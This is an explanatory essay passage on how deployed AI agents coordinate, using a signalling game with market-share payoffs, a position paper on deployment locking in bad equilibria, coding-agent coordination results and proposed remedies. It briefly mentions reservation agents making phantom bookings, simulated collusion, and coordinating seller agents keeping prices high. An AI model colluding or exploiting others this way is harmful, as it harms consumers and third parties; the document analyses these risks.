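To predict how released agents will interact with each other, a forecaster would start with a cross-play matrix of the agents people use. Each agent is a model together with its scaffold, meaning the instructions, memory and tools around it, so five models with four scaffolds each already make 20 agents.

Ten agents form 45 pairs of different agents, plus ten pairs in which an agent meets its own copy. If the seats differ, as they do for Alice and Bob in Cat and Dog, the matrix has 100 cells. Some meetings involve three agents, as in Austin, and there are 120 ways to choose three different agents from ten.

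When a developer updates one of the ten agents, 19 of the 100 cells in the matrix go out of date. If every agent is updated once a month, 190 new tests are needed each month. If some customers keep using the old version, the update adds a row and a column to the matrix instead of replacing the old ones. The developer's own tests can't replace this work. Suppose an update changes an agent's code from "on means cat" to "on means dog". The agent still scores 10 with its copies, but its score with every partner that uses the old code falls from 10 to −10.

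The matrix gives the result of each kind of meeting but not how often it occurs. To estimate frequency, the forecaster also needs each agent's share of all meetings, which can differ from its share of customers. The proportions can matter in other ways when many agents interact at once. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied simulated markets with 24 traders, using fourteen models, and in its mixed markets half the traders used one model and half another. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and each pair could divide the 24 places in 23 ways, so testing every two-model mix would require 2,093 kinds of market instead of 91.

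Coordination also depends on whether the agents adapt and the order in which companies release them. An agent with a fixed code will keep failing with partners that use the opposite code. An agent that learns may adopt the code already in use, so a company that releases first could set the convention for later ones. If two companies release at the same time, their agents may both keep switching codes and still fail to match.

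### Market shares in Cat and Dog

Cat and Dog shows why shares matter. Suppose a share q of all agents uses one code, the rest use the opposite code, and partners meet at random. A pair gets 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't. An agent with the first code therefore earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average. This is more than the safe 5 from revealing the animal if q is above 0.75. An agent with the other code earns 10 − 20q. Weighting the two by their shares gives the population average:

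q(20q − 10) + (1 − q)(10 − 20q) = 10(2q − 1)².

The average is above 5 only if q is above about 0.85, or below about 0.15, where the other code has the majority.

| Share using the majority code | Majority agent | Minority agent | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 4 | −4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 6 | −6 | 3.6 |
| 85% | 7 | −7 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 8 | −8 | 6.4 |

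When the majority makes up between 75% and 85% of the population, it does better with its code than it would if everyone revealed the animal, but the population as a whole does worse. A company with 80% of the market would see its agents earn 6 and might think the code works well, even though the other agents lose 6 per game.

The minority can't fully protect itself by being cautious. Suppose its agents reveal the animal when they play Alice but still read signals by their old code when they play Bob. With the majority at 80%, they earn 5 as Alice but average −7 as Bob, because they misread the majority's signals. Their overall average is −1. To do better, they have to change how they read signals or leave.

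These figures also depend on who meets whom. Suppose a fraction *a* of meetings is always between agents with the same code, and the rest are random. With the majority at 80%, the population average is 10*a* + 3.6(1 − *a*), which exceeds 5 when *a* is above about 22%. The minority's average is 16*a* − 6, which exceeds 5 only when *a* is above about 69%. Companies whose agents mostly deal with one another may never notice a problem that is serious for a smaller company.

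### The argument that deployment can lock in a bad equilibrium

So far the agents have entered a world that stays the same, but *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that powerful agents will change it. "Solipsistic" here means that developers train and test a system as if the world around it did not adapt to it. In the usual mathematical model, the chance of moving from one state to the next depends on the current state and action. After release, that chance also depends on the system's whole policy, because people, institutions and other companies' systems adjust to it. A high test score may therefore be a poor predictor of later performance.

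Their argument about equilibrium selection has four steps:

1. Most coordination problems have several stable outcomes, and some are much better than others.
2. A powerful new system changes which strategies are available, what others can observe and which responses pay off.
3. Near a boundary between basins of attraction, small details such as the timing or scale of a release can decide where everyone ends up.
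4. Once people and systems have adjusted to a bad outcome, habits, infrastructure and network effects can make it costly or impossible to leave.

The danger they describe is a society settling into a bad equilibrium, rather than failing to settle. In their fictional example, reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every system does its own job well, but restaurants listed as full have empty tables.

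Cat and Dog can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose all agents use one code and earn 10. A new company then releases agents with the opposite code, which immediately take 30% of the market. Signalling by the old code now earns Alice only 4, so agents that learn from their results start revealing the animal instead, which earns 5. Once everyone reveals, Bob never has to read a signal, so no agent has any reason to correct its code and the population keeps earning 5.

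If the new agents arrive in three batches of 10%, the old code still earns Alice 8 after the first batch, so the older agents keep signalling. The new agents do badly as Bob but have time to learn the old code before the next batch arrives, and the population's payoff returns to 10 each time. The larger release can also end well if agents adapt faster as Bob than as Alice, so a forecaster would need to know how fast agents learn in each role as well as the shares of old and new agents.

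Withdrawing the new agents may not undo the damage. All the remaining agents read the old code correctly, so signalling would again earn 10, but an agent that only ever reveals the animal won't find this out. The population's state then depends on its past, as in the experiments with temporary committed agents.

Trivedi and colleagues expect systems to become less predictable as they become more capable, because a system that exploits others' habits more effectively gives them more reason to change those habits. They also doubt that better prediction can solve the problem, because a widely used new system creates situations with no precedent, people react to predictions about themselves, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. People's reactions to predictions are less of an obstacle when everyone wants to make the same choice. A public forecast that most agents will use one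 code gives other developers a reason to adopt that code, which can make the forecast come true.

Their position paper reports no experiments of its own. Its evidence consists of general models of tipping points and lock-in, and cases such as simulated collusion, recommendation systems that increase polarization, and the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. These cases show that systems can do harm together while each does what its designers asked, but none shows an AI release moving a population from one known equilibrium to a worse one and leaving it there. Most share prices recovered on the day of the Flash Crash, so it is an example of instability rather than lock-in.

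### The case that capable agents will coordinate

Results from coding agents suggest the opposite. Chirra and colleagues argue that zero-shot coordination, which many researchers had expected to require new algorithms, improves as language models become more generally capable. In their tests, capable models from different companies wrote compatible programs when told to write for unfamiliar partners.

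The agents' experiment records support this interpretation. They show that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partner programs to test whether its main program could cope with them. In a version of nine-card Yokai where players have to remember the cards, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5 when paired with programs from other runs of the same model. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

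This is direct evidence from controlled tests, which the opposing argument lacks, but it comes from easier conditions. The players shared a goal, the rules were fixed, and no player gained by insisting on a favorite convention. Weaker models did much worse, and companies may keep using them because they are cheaper. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as "evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in real-world settings."

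The two positions are closer than they seem. If developers give capable agents the right instructions, clashes over arbitrary codes may become rare. But that wouldn't settle who gets the better deal when interests differ, or stop other people and systems from adjusting to the agents in harmful ways. Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition will push developers towards cooperation. Competition rewards cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, recognize one another and build reputations, but agents may be anonymous and developers can retrain them at any time.

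### What each remedy assumes

The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much developers have to agree on beforehand. The table applies them to Cat and Dog, with 80% of agents using the majority code.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 |
| Common protocol with a message for each animal | Everyone can send and understand the message | 10 |
| One published code | Everyone foresees the situation and follows the code | 10 |
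| Shared principle: avoid arbitrary codes | Everyone interprets the principle the same way | 5 |
| Test before release | Developers can get realistic partners and act on the result | 3.6 until someone changes an agent |

A common protocol works best when agents have no channel for communicating or an ambiguous one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two existing protocols, A2A and MCP, which standardize how agents communicate and use tools. Such a protocol could let two cars exchange messages on a narrow street, but the companies would still need a convention for which car goes first if both ask for priority.

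Published conventions can settle that kind of question, as the written guide did in Hanabi, but only for situations that someone has thought of. Companies also need one common document or a rule about which company adapts. If two companies publish their own conventions and then each adopts the other's, their agents still fail to coordinate.

Shared principles cover situations that nobody has foreseen, so they suit general-purpose agents. Their drawback is that they are cautious. When 90% of agents use one code, a rule to reveal the animal lowers the population's average payoff from 6.4 to 5 and each majority agent's payoff by 3. A dominant company would have little reason to agree to it. At 80%, the rule helps the population as a whole, but majority agents still lose 1 per game and the majority might want something in return.

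Tests before release require the least prior agreement, but they don't fix the problems they reveal. A developer also needs access to other companies' current agents, and the results go out of date whenever any of the agents is updated. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes testing agents in a simulated market over time to see how they attract and keep users while competing. Such tests can show effects that one-off tests miss, but an agent may win users and still coordinate badly with other companies' agents, as the agent of the company with 80% of the market does in Cat and Dog.

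Trivedi and colleagues want tests in which an agent's partners change strategy in response to it. They say that such a test must specify how the partners learn and which kind of equilibrium it is meant to measure, and that its scores must be comparable across populations of partners. They think no existing method meets all of these requirements.

All four remedies can do harm when the agents are competing sellers, because better coordination can also help them keep prices high.
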